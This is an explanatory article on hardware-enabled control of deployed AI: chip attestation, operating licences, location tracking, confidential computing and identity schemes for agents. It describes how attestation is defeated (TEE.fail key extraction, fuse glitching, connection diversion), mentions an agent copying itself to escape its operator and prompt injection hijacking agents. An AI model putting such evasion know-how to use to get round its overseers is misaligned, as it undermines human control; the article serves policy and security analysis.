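# Hardware-based identity and remote control of deployed AI systems

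## What hardware-based control of AI systems means

Hardware-based control of AI systems uses functions inside computer chips to identify the machine running an AI model, report on what that machine does, and change, slow or stop it remotely. An AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are fixed by training and determine how the model behaves. A deployed AI system is a model in use, together with the hardware and software that run it. That hardware is often an AI chip, a processor built for this work, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia sells to data centres. Writers on AI policy use the term "hardware-enabled mechanism" for a chip function that reports on or restricts the chip's use.

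Ordinary products already have similar functions. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives several examples. Hardware in the iPhone blocks unauthorised applications, Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and many video games use a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating. The AI proposals go further, because the party doing the checking might be a regulator or a foreign government, and the chip's owner might have the money and motive to defeat the check. CNAS concedes that commercial versions are not usually built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

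### Who can already control a deployed system

How much a hardware function would add depends on who has a grip on the system without it.

Many people use AI models hosted by their developers, which keep the parameters in a data centre and receive users' requests over the internet. The developer can record each request and reply, replace the parameters, block an account or close the service. Most developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which can also cut them off. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that whoever possesses a chip can crudely control it by disconnecting it from the network or the power supply. But a cloud company would need extra monitoring to tell which model a tenant is running, or whether the work is AI at all. A government with jurisdiction over either company can order it to help. Special hardware therefore adds little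 to the developer's own control over a hosted model, but it could give outsiders a way to check the developer's claims.

Once a model's parameters are on a customer's machines, whether the developer has published them for anyone to download or licensed them to a single firm, the customer can inspect the model, retrain it, remove its safeguards and keep running it for years. The developer can offer a better version but cannot recall the old one, and it learns nothing about how the customer uses the model unless the customer's software sends that information back. A licence contract lets the developer sue, but going to court is a slow way to stop someone using a model. A cloud company can still cut off a customer that rents its chips, but if the customer owns them, outsiders need its cooperation or the force of law. They also have to find the copy, which may be hard because running one copy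 of a large model may take only a few dozen chips. Thieves who steal a model's parameters are in the same position as the customer, except that they have not signed a licence.

A software agent is a program that repeatedly calls a model and turns the model's output into actions, such as running code, sending e-mail or placing orders. Control over the agent is split among several parties. The person or firm operating it can read its logs, edit its instructions and end the program. If it relies on a hosted model, the host can refuse its requests. The websites and services it uses can block its account. Each party sees a different part of what the agent does. The host sees text but may not know who is behind it, while a website sees an account's behaviour but may not know that a model is involved. An agent built on downloaded parameters has no host to refuse its requests, and an agent that managed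 to copy itself to other machines would also escape its operator's control.

A robot or vehicle carries a computer and may run some or all of its model on board so that it keeps working when the connection drops. A person standing next to it can often press an emergency stop or cut the power. The manufacturer can send new software and collect telemetry (measurements that the device transmits automatically), but only if it designed the product for that and the product is online. Stopping also needs more care than in a data centre, because a car whose computer shuts down on a motorway is dangerous. Current proposals mostly do not cover the chips inside robots. For example, CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes mechanisms primarily for specialised data-centre chips.

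### Why look to hardware

An AI model's parameters are stored in a file that anyone who has it can copy at almost no cost, and deleting the original doesn't affect the copies. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* compares this problem to the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method. Laws can do little to control an algorithm once it has been released. Chips, by contrast, are physical goods, so a seller can refuse to supply them, and capacity that one group is using is unavailable to others.

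Large collections of chips are also hard to hide and possible to count. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that most AI companies wanted in 2023 and 2024, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Few firms supply the technology for such a cluster. According to the paper's market figures, which date from 2020 to 2023, TSMC of Taiwan had about 90 per cent of the contract market for the most advanced chips, the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the lithography machines TSMC relied on, and Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPU designs. A rule aimed at these products would leave nearly all other electronics unaffected. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, put high-end AI chips at less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced as of 2023, or fewer than one in 400,000.

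More recent figures mostly support this picture. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, covers five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) which account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of that capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. However, Huawei is Chinese, so an arrangement among American companies and their allies would not reach every chip. The available totals are also estimates rather than exact counts. Epoch AI puts cumulative sales at roughly the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but it infers its totals from earnings reports, media coverage and analysts' estimates, and its uncertainty ranges typically span about a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

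Much of the reasoning behind hardware-based control was developed for training, which needs enormous clusters, and it applies only partly to deployment. Running models for the public takes a great deal of hardware in total. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* cites an estimate by Amazon's cloud division that running models, rather than training them, made up 90 per cent of its machine-learning workload. A service with millions of users therefore uses a noticeable share of the world's chips, but a single private copy does not, and the paper accepts that governing computing power works less well for small deployments, especially when the parameters are freely available. Hardware controls are thus most effective for large hosted services, which developers and cloud companies already have plenty of control over, and much less effective for scattered copies, where control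 is most lacking. Building a mechanism into every capable chip would narrow that gap, but only as new chips replaced old ones, and only if the rule covered consumer products, which most proposals deliberately exclude.

Governments can count chips and withhold them with ordinary export controls, but these controls act at the moment of sale. Afterwards, according to CNAS, neither the exporter nor the US Department of Commerce has a reliable way to know who holds a chip or what it is doing, so officials write broad rules that also restrict harmless buyers. A hardware-enabled mechanism, built into the chip itself, is an attempt to leave someone other than the holder with some control after the sale.

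### Identifying, observing, and changing or stopping

Hardware-based control of AI systems covers three functions that the debate often treats as one. Identifying a system means establishing which particular chip, robot or copy of a program it is. Observing it means learning about its condition or activity, such as its location, workload or loaded software. Changing or stopping it means altering its parameters, rules or firmware, limiting its speed, or shutting it down.

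The main proposals draw part of this distinction. CNAS separates "verification", in which a chip's user makes claims that another party can check, from "operating licences", which are signed, expiring permissions that the chip needs in order to run. O'Gara and colleagues separate mechanisms that give governments and auditors visibility from mechanisms that enforce rules. Identification tends to get little attention in both schemes, though much depends on it. An inspector can do little with a location report without knowing which chip sent it, and a licence meant for one chip must not work on another.

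Observing a chip and stopping it are separate abilities, and a mechanism may provide only one of them. A location check can show which country a chip is in, but it reveals nothing about the chip's computations and cannot slow them down. Under offline licensing, by contrast, a regulator can stop a chip without learning what it was doing. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a version in which a chip is disabled unless it has an up-to-date licence, which the regulator can decline to renew. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, an advocacy essay by Anthony Aguirre, applies the same idea to models in use. A licence would cover a set amount of computation, and a user who ran out would need new permission to continue.

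A location report can show where a chip is, but disabling the chip would take a second mechanism. O'Gara and colleagues treat location checks and licensing as separate mechanisms, yet at one point they blur the distinction by suggesting that reliable location reports could offer a way both to find smuggled chips and to deactivate them. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a means of tracking exported AI chips. As Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) notes, the bill would let officials find a diverted chip but not disable it. Bill Foster, one of its sponsors in the House of Representatives, plans a separate proposal for 2027 under which advanced processors would need a licence to operate.

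The distinction matters because the objections differ too. An operating licence might give someone the power to turn off a hospital's computers, while a chip that can prove its serial number gives nobody that power. Someone can therefore consistently favour chip identification and oppose operating licences.

### From trusted computing to legislation

The idea predates the current wave of AI. In October 1999 Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft founded an alliance to promote "trusted computing", in which hardware inside a personal computer checks and certifies the software that the computer runs. The alliance published its first specification in 2001. Its successor, the Trusted Computing Group, turned the work into a widely used security chip, the Trusted Platform Module, amid a long dispute over whether such hardware protects or restrains a computer's owner. The idea became more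 closely tied to AI policy in October 2023, when the US Department of Commerce extended its export controls on AI chips and asked for hardware designs that could limit the training of large models. CNAS published *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, in January 2024. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* followed in February, and Heim, Anderljung and colleagues describe it in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* as a collaboration between nineteen researchers from academia, civil society and industry. RAND, an American research institute, published its own study of hardware-enabled mechanisms the same year. Legislators took up the narrowest part of the programme, chip location, with the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the act by November 2026, according to The Korea Times'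 *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had cleared it for the final text, which Congress had still to pass. Nvidia had meanwhile announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to use a tool that verifies which chips they have and where those chips are. The tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

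### The technical vocabulary

Every mechanism of this kind relies on a handful of tools from cryptography and chip design.

A hash is a short string of fixed length that a computer calculates from a file of any size. Changing one character in the file produces a completely different hash, and if the hashing method is sound, nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. Two parties can therefore compare hashes to confirm that they hold the same model or program without sending each other the file.

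A digital signature shows who approved a message and that nobody has altered it since. The signer creates it with a secret key that no one else holds, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows only that the holder of the secret key signed the message, not that the message is true.

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a specific device or organisation. A chip maker can issue one for each chip it produces, so that anyone who trusts the maker's key can verify the chip's signatures. The chip's secret key and certificate together form its device identity.

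Firmware is the low-level software, stored on a device, that controls the hardware. It starts the chip and manages settings such as clock speed and power. Manufacturers can design a chip to run only firmware that carries their signature. They can also replace firmware after a sale, and so add new functions to chips that customers already own. The offline-licensing design of 2024 would reach existing chips this way.

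A root of trust is the small part of a chip that holds the device's secret key and that other parties trust without further proof. It checks the first piece of firmware before the chip runs it, that firmware checks the next piece, and so on up to the main software. It can also sign a report of what the chip has loaded so that a distant party can check it, which is called remote attestation. An attacker who extracts the secret key can forge these reports, so everything above the root of trust depends on the key staying secret.

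A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter through software. A customer can use one to run confidential work on a rented machine. A regulator could use one to obtain figures that the owner has not doctored, without seeing the owner's data or code. An owner with a laboratory and physical access to the chip is harder to guard against.

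## How a device proves what it is and what it runs

Remote attestation is a short exchange between a chip and a verifier. The verifier sends a random number, the chip returns it in a signed report with its identity and a record of its software, and the verifier checks the report. Location checks and operating licences both need some version of this exchange, because otherwise an owner could write a program that imitates a compliant chip.

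### From the factory to the signed report

At the factory, the maker either writes a secret key into the chip's fuses, microscopic links that change state only once, or has the chip generate a key internally. Nobody outside should see the secret key, but the maker issues a certificate for the matching public key. Since every chip has its own key, anyone who collects a chip's reports can link them, although cryptographers have devised anonymous forms of attestation.

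Each time the chip starts, the chain of checks that begins at the root of trust also produces a record, made up of a hash of each component taken before that component runs. The Trusted Platform Module condenses such a record into a running value:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next component)

Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so changing, skipping or reordering a component gives a different result. Malicious software that loads late cannot hide that it was loaded, because it would have to find an input that returns the running value to the expected one, which a sound hashing method makes infeasible.

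Besides recording the firmware they load, many chips have "secure boot", which blocks firmware that lacks the maker's signature. An old version with a known flaw still carries a valid signature, so secure boot may let it run unless the maker has separately revoked it. The record lets a distant verifier see which version the chip loaded.

The chip signs the record together with the verifier's random number, or nonce. Without the nonce, an owner could save a good report on Monday, load different software on Tuesday and send Monday's report.

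The verifier checks the signature against the public key in the chip's certificate and confirms that the certificate comes from the maker. It then checks whether the maker has revoked the certificate, as the maker should if it learns that someone has extracted the chip's key. Finally, it compares the hashes with the values the maker has published for approved software.

Attestation has no effect unless access to something depends on the result. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) points out that a verifier needs privileges to grant or withhold, and that logging reports that nobody reads does nothing for security. A regulator would therefore need to control something the chip's user wants, such as a licence, a network connection or a decryption key.

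### One accepted report and one rejected

Suppose an AI developer licenses a model to a customer who runs it on their own GPU. The developer sends the parameters encrypted and releases the decryption key only to a GPU that passes attestation. In March, firmware version 4 is the newest, and the GPU passes. In May the GPU's maker finds a security flaw in version 4 and releases version 5, and the developer changes its policy to require it. In June the customer restarts the machine without having installed the update.

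| Check | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Random number | Matches the one sent | Matches the one sent |
| Signature | Valid | Valid |
| Chip's certificate | From the maker, not revoked | From the maker, not revoked |
| Firmware hash | Matches the maker's value for version 4 | Matches the maker's value for version 4 |
| Oldest version the developer accepts | 4 | 5 |
| Result | Developer sends the key | Developer withholds the key |

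Everything in the June report is true. The chip is genuine and nobody has altered its firmware, but version 4 no longer meets the requirement. The customer cannot edit the version number in the report, because the signature would stop matching. The customer can fix the problem by installing version 5 and trying again.

The maker could cause the same rejection for everyone at once. Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* describes a service that verifiers use to check whether the certificate behind a file of expected values is still valid. If Nvidia revoked that certificate, verifiers relying on the service would stop trusting the file and would reject firmware that depended on it.

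Verifiers have good reason to be strict about old firmware. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed a flaw in AMD's server processors that let a malicious cloud company forge attestation reports without touching the hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD released firmware updates, but a verifier that still accepts the earlier firmware could accept forged reports.

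Flawed firmware might also misreport its own version. A scheme called DICE addresses this by having the chip derive its signing key partly from a hash of the firmware, so old firmware cannot obtain the new version's key. Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, a guide to the results of its attestation checks, includes a related test in which the firmware identifier in the chip's certificate must match the one in the report.

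A machine that has not been tampered with can still fail attestation. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists failures that may come from a bug in the driver (the program through which the host computer uses the GPU) or from data corrupted in transit. The Trusted Computing Group warns that one wrong result could cause hardware worth millions of dollars to be rejected, and that a large AI supercomputer has almost no spare parts. Such errors would matter far more if a failed report shut down a chip than if it only delayed a job.

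### What Nvidia's GPUs report

Nvidia says that its data-centre GPUs have authenticated their start-up firmware since the Volta generation, and that the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, introduced the on-chip root of trust and the signed start-up record.

A verifier learns the GPU's model and unique identifier, the versions of its driver and start-up firmware, and whether their hashes match the expected values. It also learns whether secure boot is on, whether the debugging functions (which could expose the chip's contents) are off, and whether each certificate involved is valid, expired or revoked.

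Nvidia is involved in every step. It makes the chip, certifies the key, publishes the expected values and runs a cloud service that checks the report. A verifier can run the checks itself with Nvidia's software kit, but it still needs Nvidia's certificates and expected values. So a government that distrusted Nvidia, or the government with power over Nvidia, would gain little from running its own checks.

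Open standards keep the formats public. The Trusted Platform Module's specification, TPM 2.0, is an international ISO/IEC standard. Nvidia's GPUs communicate with their drivers through SPDM, an industry protocol for requesting certificates and measurements and for setting up an encrypted channel. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, has produced a shared vocabulary for attestation, a format for results (the Entity Attestation Token) and a format for expected values (CoRIM). Nvidia publishes expected values for its GPUs in an older format, SWID, but has adopted CoRIM for network devices, as its *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes. Common formats make it easier for one verifier to handle chips from several makers, but someone must still decide which firmware the verifier should accept.

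### From Hopper to Blackwell

GPU attestation is part of confidential computing, which uses trusted execution environments to hide data from whoever runs the machine. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the same start-up checks and attestation steps for Hopper and its successor, Blackwell. The main change is how the hardware protects data moving between chips.

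Large models often run across several GPUs. In Hopper's eight-GPU confidential mode, data passes between the GPUs unencrypted, so anyone able to tap those links could read it. Blackwell encrypts this traffic. Both generations can exchange data with the host processor through a "bounce buffer", an area of ordinary memory where one side writes encrypted data for the other to read. Blackwell can also encrypt the connection directly, using two standards called TDISP and IDE. This is faster because it avoids the extra copying, but the host processor must support it too. In its August release notes, Nvidia (2025) listed the B200, a Blackwell GPU, as working with a bounce buffer.

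Both generations depend heavily on the host, which needs an Intel or AMD processor with its own trusted execution environment (TDX on Intel, SEV-SNP on AMD). That environment runs a protected virtual machine, a simulated computer that the real machine's operator cannot look into. The GPU's driver runs in this virtual machine, where it agrees on encryption keys with the GPU and collects the GPU's report. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes the GPU's protection as an extension of the processor's. A careful verifier checks both the processor and the GPU, and Intel documents an arrangement in which its own service checks the processor and Nvidia's checks the GPU.

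If the processor's protection fails, a system that protects nothing can still present a genuine GPU report. Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, uses the company's own processors. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises a single protected domain covering 72 GPUs and 36 processors. This design would reduce reliance on Intel and AMD but concentrate even more trust in Nvidia.

The confidential mode is also optional, and whoever runs the machine has to switch it on. In that mode, programs run on the GPU only after attestation succeeds. A customer who wants to protect its data has good reason to insist on the mode, but an owner trying to avoid oversight would leave it off unless a law or licence condition required it.

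### What the SL5 standard would require

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out what chips would need to protect the most valuable AI models from the most capable states. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, a term from a 2024 RAND report. The standard assumes attackers equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It is a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force, which thanks security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, for their contributions.

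Under the draft, each AI chip would keep its identity key in a dedicated secure component that the host cannot read. The chip would accept only firmware signed by its maker, even if someone had full control of the host, and would check a signature on every other program before running it. Chips would authenticate one another directly before exchanging data and encrypt the links between them. The chip, not the host, would control who can read its memory. Before accepting a delivery, buyers would test a sample of chips to see whether the memory protection works, the attestation reports can be verified and the chips reject unsigned firmware.

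Thiergart and colleagues note that Blackwell's memory isolation and code checks still depend on the host processor's trusted environment. They point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, as evidence that a chip can leave the host out of the trusted part of the system. They also warn that signing each program is not enough, because an attacker could combine several approved operations into a sequence that leaks data. Fixing such gaps takes years because the maker has to design the features into the silicon, so a buyer cannot have them added to a chip already on sale.

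Unlike most proposals for regulating chips, the draft assumes that the owner wants the protection to work. It places the chips in guarded rooms with interlocking doors and a rule that nobody enters alone. A regulator checking a reluctant owner could use many of the same chip features, but the guards would work for the owner.

### What a valid report does not show

A valid report is evidence that a genuine chip loaded particular software, but it does not show who is using the chip or why. *GPU Claims* has entries for hardware, firmware, drivers and certificates, but none for the user, the purpose or the AI model. If a hospital and a criminal gang ran the same driver and firmware on the same type of GPU, their reports would differ only in details such as the chip's identifier and the random number. Developers can extend the record, for instance by having an attested program hash a model's parameters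 or run an auditor's tests in private, but the verifier then has to trust that program too.

An attestation report also does not show that the software is safe. A hash establishes that the software is the version the verifier expected, but that version may be full of bugs or contain a deliberate back door. The Trusted Computing Group accepts that a hash is meaningful only when it is tied to something like an audit. It suggests, among other things, publishing the software with a permanent public log of every version so that an operator cannot secretly install a malicious one, but somebody still has to read the code. Nvidia goes too far when it describes attestation as confirming that systems are "operating as intended", because a system can pass every check and still do something that neither its maker nor its user intended.

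Another limit is that the start-up record covers only what the chip loaded at the beginning, so a program can pass the check and misbehave an hour later. Frequent repeat checks help, and Thiergart and colleagues call for continuous verification with a log that reveals any alteration, but a fresh report still covers only what the chip measures.

A verifier can receive a good report and still send data to the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that attackers could divert some connections so that a user checked a legitimate server but sent data to a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. Meta's system for private AI processing in WhatsApp was among the affected products.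 For oversight, a report has to be bound to the particular machine and connection that the verifier cares about, and engineers have not yet fully worked out how to do that.

### When the attacker owns the machine

All of this assumes the secret key stays secret. In October 2025 researchers announced TEE.fail, an attack in which they used physical access to extract attestation keys from servers with Intel and AMD processors. Some of the keys came from fully updated machines with trusted status, according to The Hacker News (2025). The affected environments included Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the two that Hopper and Blackwell rely on.

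The attack also defeated Nvidia's GPU attestation, even though the keys came from the host processors. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers' explanation that Nvidia's system uses the host's protected virtual machine as its anchor of trust. A few weeks earlier, researchers had announced two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, on servers with an older type of memory. Another related attack followed in September 2026. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that it allowed forged attestation on Intel's TDX, had more limited effects on AMD, and could not be fixed with a simple software patch.

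Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to withstand attacks that require physical access. Nvidia acknowledged TEE.fail, according to CyberInsider, and Nertney and Mandakolathur had already said that its GPUs do not protect against "sophisticated physical attacks". But *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* estimates that the TEE.fail attack costs only $1,000 and takes 15 minutes.

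The makers' position is reasonable for a cloud customer. Large data centres have armed guards, biometric locks and cameras to stop strangers from modifying servers. The customer trusts the cloud company to keep intruders out, and uses attestation mainly to guard against compromised software and curious staff.

Oversight is hardest when the owner is unwilling, because the owner controls the building. Nobody will interrupt an attack, and the owner can take months over it, ruin a few chips while practising and hire specialists. A government could do this on a large scale. Attacks can also target things other than attestation keys. In November 2026, TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* reported a researcher's claim to have altered supposedly unchangeable fuses on an older Nvidia chip, restoring memory and computing power that the company had disabled. She had the chip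 and wanted to remove a restriction, which is the position a chip owner under an operating licence would be in.

The damage from one stolen key depends partly on which reports the verifier accepts. If it accepts a report from any genuine chip, an attacker can use one key to forge reports for a whole warehouse of machines. If it keeps a register and expects one report from each listed chip, the attacker has to extract a key for every machine they want to disguise. The verifier can also check whether one identity appears in several places, and the maker can revoke a key once it learns of the theft. A careful thief is still hard to detect, because a forged signature is identical in form to a real one.

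Some engineers want a device's report to rely on a second root of trust as well as the chip maker's. *Mind the Gap* presents a protocol that adds one belonging to the data-centre operator, so that the report also shows that the chip is in a trusted facility. Intel has announced its own scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsement, aimed at physical attacks. A second root of trust would help a customer who trusts the operator, but it would do little for a regulator who suspects the operator unless someone independent held the second key.

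### Tamper-evident and tamper-proof

"Tamper-resistant" is a fairer description of secure chips than "tamper-proof", which would mean that a chip keeps its secrets no matter what its owner does to it. Engineers can make an attack slower, more expensive and more likely to destroy the chip, but marketing material sometimes promises full protection. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats a claim by Vaultody, a company that safeguards digital assets, that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". The TEE.fail results contradict that claim, at least for the server processors that the researchers tested.

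An attacker may be able to extract secrets from a tamper-evident device, but the attack leaves traces, such as a broken seal or a damaged coating. Tamper evidence is a more modest goal and probably a more achievable one, but someone has to inspect the device. Some devices also erase their keys when attacked, so the chip can no longer attest, and the missing attestation exposes the owner's tampering. The SL5 draft calls for mechanisms that detect tampering, with erasure as one possible response, and extends the protection to the computing cores, where data must be unencrypted while the chip processes it. It also calls for physical inspections, using methods such as X-rays and electrical tests.

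Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips instead of opening every server. If an owner has tampered with 100 chips out of 10,000, an inspector who examines 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them, provided the traces are unmistakable. If the owner has tampered with only one chip, the chance falls to 3 per cent. Spot checks therefore work well only if cheating requires tampering with many chips, which is another reason for a verifier to insist on a separate report from each registered chip.

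## Giving an identity to a model, an agent or a robot

Attestation verifies a chip's identity but gives little information about the AI running on it. A cloud company may rent the same GPU to a hospital in the morning and a games studio in the afternoon, and each will load its own model. A popular model runs on thousands of GPUs at once. Each copy usually handles requests from many customers together, so one chip may be working for hundreds of people at the same time.

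Agents are even harder to identify. An agent's program and stored notes may sit on one machine while the model it calls runs in another country. Barros (2025) points out in *Trusted Identities for AI Agents* that software agents have no fixed device. One may exist for a few milliseconds in an on-demand cloud function, and another may run for months across several regions. An operator can move or copy an agent without changing the hardware.

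### The links someone has to record

To work out which AI did something, an investigator needs to identify the device, the model version, the running instance and the operator, meaning the person or firm responsible for the instance. An instance is one copy of the model in operation, with its own instructions and memory, and it connects the device, model version and operator.

| Link | Possible evidence | What breaks it |
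|---|---|---|
| Instance and device | An attestation report from the machine | Someone moves the instance, copies it or restarts it elsewhere |
| Instance and model version | A hash of the parameters, taken by an attested program | Someone retrains or compresses the model, or its host switches to a new version |
| Instance and operator | A registration backed by an identity check | The operator sells the agent, loses its credentials to a thief or lets it start other agents |

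Some broken links matter more than others. For example, a freight company's agent might use a hosted model to book lorries. If the cloud company moves the agent's program to another server overnight, the device record becomes wrong, but this will rarely matter to anyone investigating a bad booking. If the host replaces the model with a new version, the agent may behave differently even though the freight company has changed nothing, and an investigator with the old record will test the wrong model. If the freight company sells its booking business and nobody updates the register, a victim may sue the wrong firm.

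Hashes are an awkward way to identify model versions because they only show whether two files are identical. Engineers often compress a model's parameters so that it fits on cheaper hardware. The compressed model behaves almost the same but has a completely different hash. Two agents with identical parameters can also behave very differently if one answers customers' questions and the other has access to a bank account. A useful record would therefore also include each agent's instructions and tools, which operators change far more often than the parameters.

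Copying an agent produces two agents with the same memory and instructions, so someone has to decide which one keeps the old identity. The cleanest rule is probably to give every copy a new identity that names its parent, though this would produce an enormous register for agents that last only milliseconds.

### StarHub's SIM-based scheme

StarHub, a telecoms company in Singapore, wants to identify agents through the SIM in a customer's phone. A SIM is a secure chip that holds a subscriber number and a secret key. When the phone joins the network, the network sends a challenge, and the SIM uses the key to compute the answer without revealing it. Computer Weekly's *StarHub to trial SIM-based IDs for governing AI agents* reports that the company plans to build on the SIM's permanent identity by assigning a unique ID, in real time, to every agent running on the device. The service was a proof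 of concept, with trials due by the middle of summer 2026.

Volkan Sevindik, StarHub's chief technology officer, thinks a phone may soon run more than 1,000 agents, and he worries that some will quietly pass photos or banking details to third parties. StarHub's service would show which internet addresses an agent contacts, what data it shares and which prompts it uses. If the agent misbehaves, StarHub could cut its connection, which is the only intervention the company describes. This would not change the agent's instructions or its model's parameters, and an agent whose model runs on the phone could keep working offline with whatever it can access there.

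StarHub would control the whole arrangement. It provides the SIM, runs the network and operates "guardian agents", AI systems that watch other agents on its mobile, broadband and television networks. Sevindik says he wants to protect customers "without you knowing it", which suggests that they would have little say in what StarHub blocks. He also says that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority has shown interest. StarHub is talking to insurers about a package that would protect customers financially if, for example, an agent leaked their data.

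An ordinary SIM identifies a subscription, and StarHub has not said whether each agent would get its own secret key on the chip or only a label that other software attaches to its traffic. A malicious program could copy such a label. StarHub has also not explained how it would read prompts, which apps normally encrypt before sending, or how it would handle an agent that runs in a distant data centre and only appears on the phone's screen. A phone on another company's Wi-Fi could bypass StarHub's network.

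The aims of the trial are just as vague. StarHub has not said how many customers would take part, how it would decide that an agent is malicious or how many false alarms it would tolerate. It also does not appear to have announced that the trial has begun, so the scheme is best treated as a plan for now.

### Hosting the SIM away from the agent

Barros had proposed a different use of SIM technology in April 2025, based on the eSIM, a programmable SIM soldered into a device. A mobile operator can install a subscriber's profile on an eSIM remotely. An agent has no device of its own, so the operator would keep the secure chip in its data centre and let the agent use it over the internet.

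To get an identity for its agent, a company would ask the operator for a profile and describe the agent with, for example, a public key or an attestation report from the machine that runs it. The operator would then create a subscriber number and a secret key and store them in secure hardware.

Later, a bank's server might challenge the agent to prove its identity. The agent would forward the challenge to the operator's "identity gateway", which would check that the agent is running in an approved environment and has kept within its limits, such as ten authentications a minute. If so, the secure hardware would compute the answer and the gateway would send it back. The agent never holds the key, so a thief who copied the agent's files would not get the key. The operator could log every use of the identity and withdraw it immediately without changing the agent's code. Unlike StarHub, the operator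 would see none of the agent's traffic except its requests for proof of identity.

An ordinary phone proves its identity by having the SIM. Barros's scheme relies on attestation instead, so it has attestation's weaknesses. The proposal lists Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV among the environments a gateway could trust, and both later proved vulnerable to the TEE.fail attack. An attacker who can forge an attestation report could get the gateway to sign for an impostor. The scheme also assumes that the operator's gateway and hardware are secure. If they are not, every agent that relies on them is exposed.

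Attackers can also hijack a genuine agent. *Why standards are key to agentic AI security and digital IDs*, from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, names two key risks: identity spoofing and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read. A hosted SIM makes spoofing harder, but the gateway would still authenticate an agent that follows instructions hidden in a web page, because the agent is still running its approved program in its approved environment. If the agent calls a hosted model, the gateway would also not detect a change of model, because the attestation covers the agent's program and not the model's parameters in the host's data centre.

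Barros acknowledges that existing standards do not allow for any of this. Under the rules of the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, an operator needs a hardware number called an EID to install a profile, and an agent has none. The 3GPP, which writes the technical standards for mobile networks, assumes that a SIM authenticates through a radio modem, but a cloud agent may have only an internet connection. There are also no standards for storing many customers' SIMs in a shared vault or for tying a profile to attested software. The proposal includes no prototype or measurements, so nobody knows whether a gateway could issue profiles fast enough for agents that last a few seconds.

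Barros compares SIMs with the credentials that agents can already use. An API key, which is a kind of password for software, works for anyone who copies it. A certificate is safer, but only if its secret key is stored securely. A Trusted Platform Module protects the key well, but companies have no worldwide system for trusting one another's modules, whereas mobile operators already recognise one another's SIMs. This mutual recognition is the best argument for the proposal, because any competent cloud company could keep an agent's key in secure hardware and sign on request. The operators would add their network of agreements, but those agreements do not yet cover software.

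### Tying an agent to someone responsible

Identifying an agent is of little help to someone it has defrauded unless the identity can be traced to a person or firm. HKT Payment, a Hong Kong payments company, is working on this link. Media OutReach Newswire's *HKT Payment joins regulatory sandbox for AI identity verification* (2026), a company announcement, describes an "Agentic ID" that would bind each agent to a verified individual or business. It uses signed credentials and zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Hong Kong's financial regulators chose the company in August 2026 to run a pilot on payments that agents initiate. The company argues that existing customer-identification rules do not settle how to verify an agent or who is responsible for what it does.

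Payments are a sensible place to start because a payment company can refuse unregistered agents, which gives operators a reason to register. On much of the internet, operators can just not mention that they are using an agent. HKT's description covers the agent and the person or firm behind it, but not the model, so an operator could presumably switch models and keep the same ID.

Singapore's government has so far relied on guidance. Its framework for agentic AI advises organisations to make agents' actions traceable through identity management, according to a summary by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

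### China's code for humanoid robots

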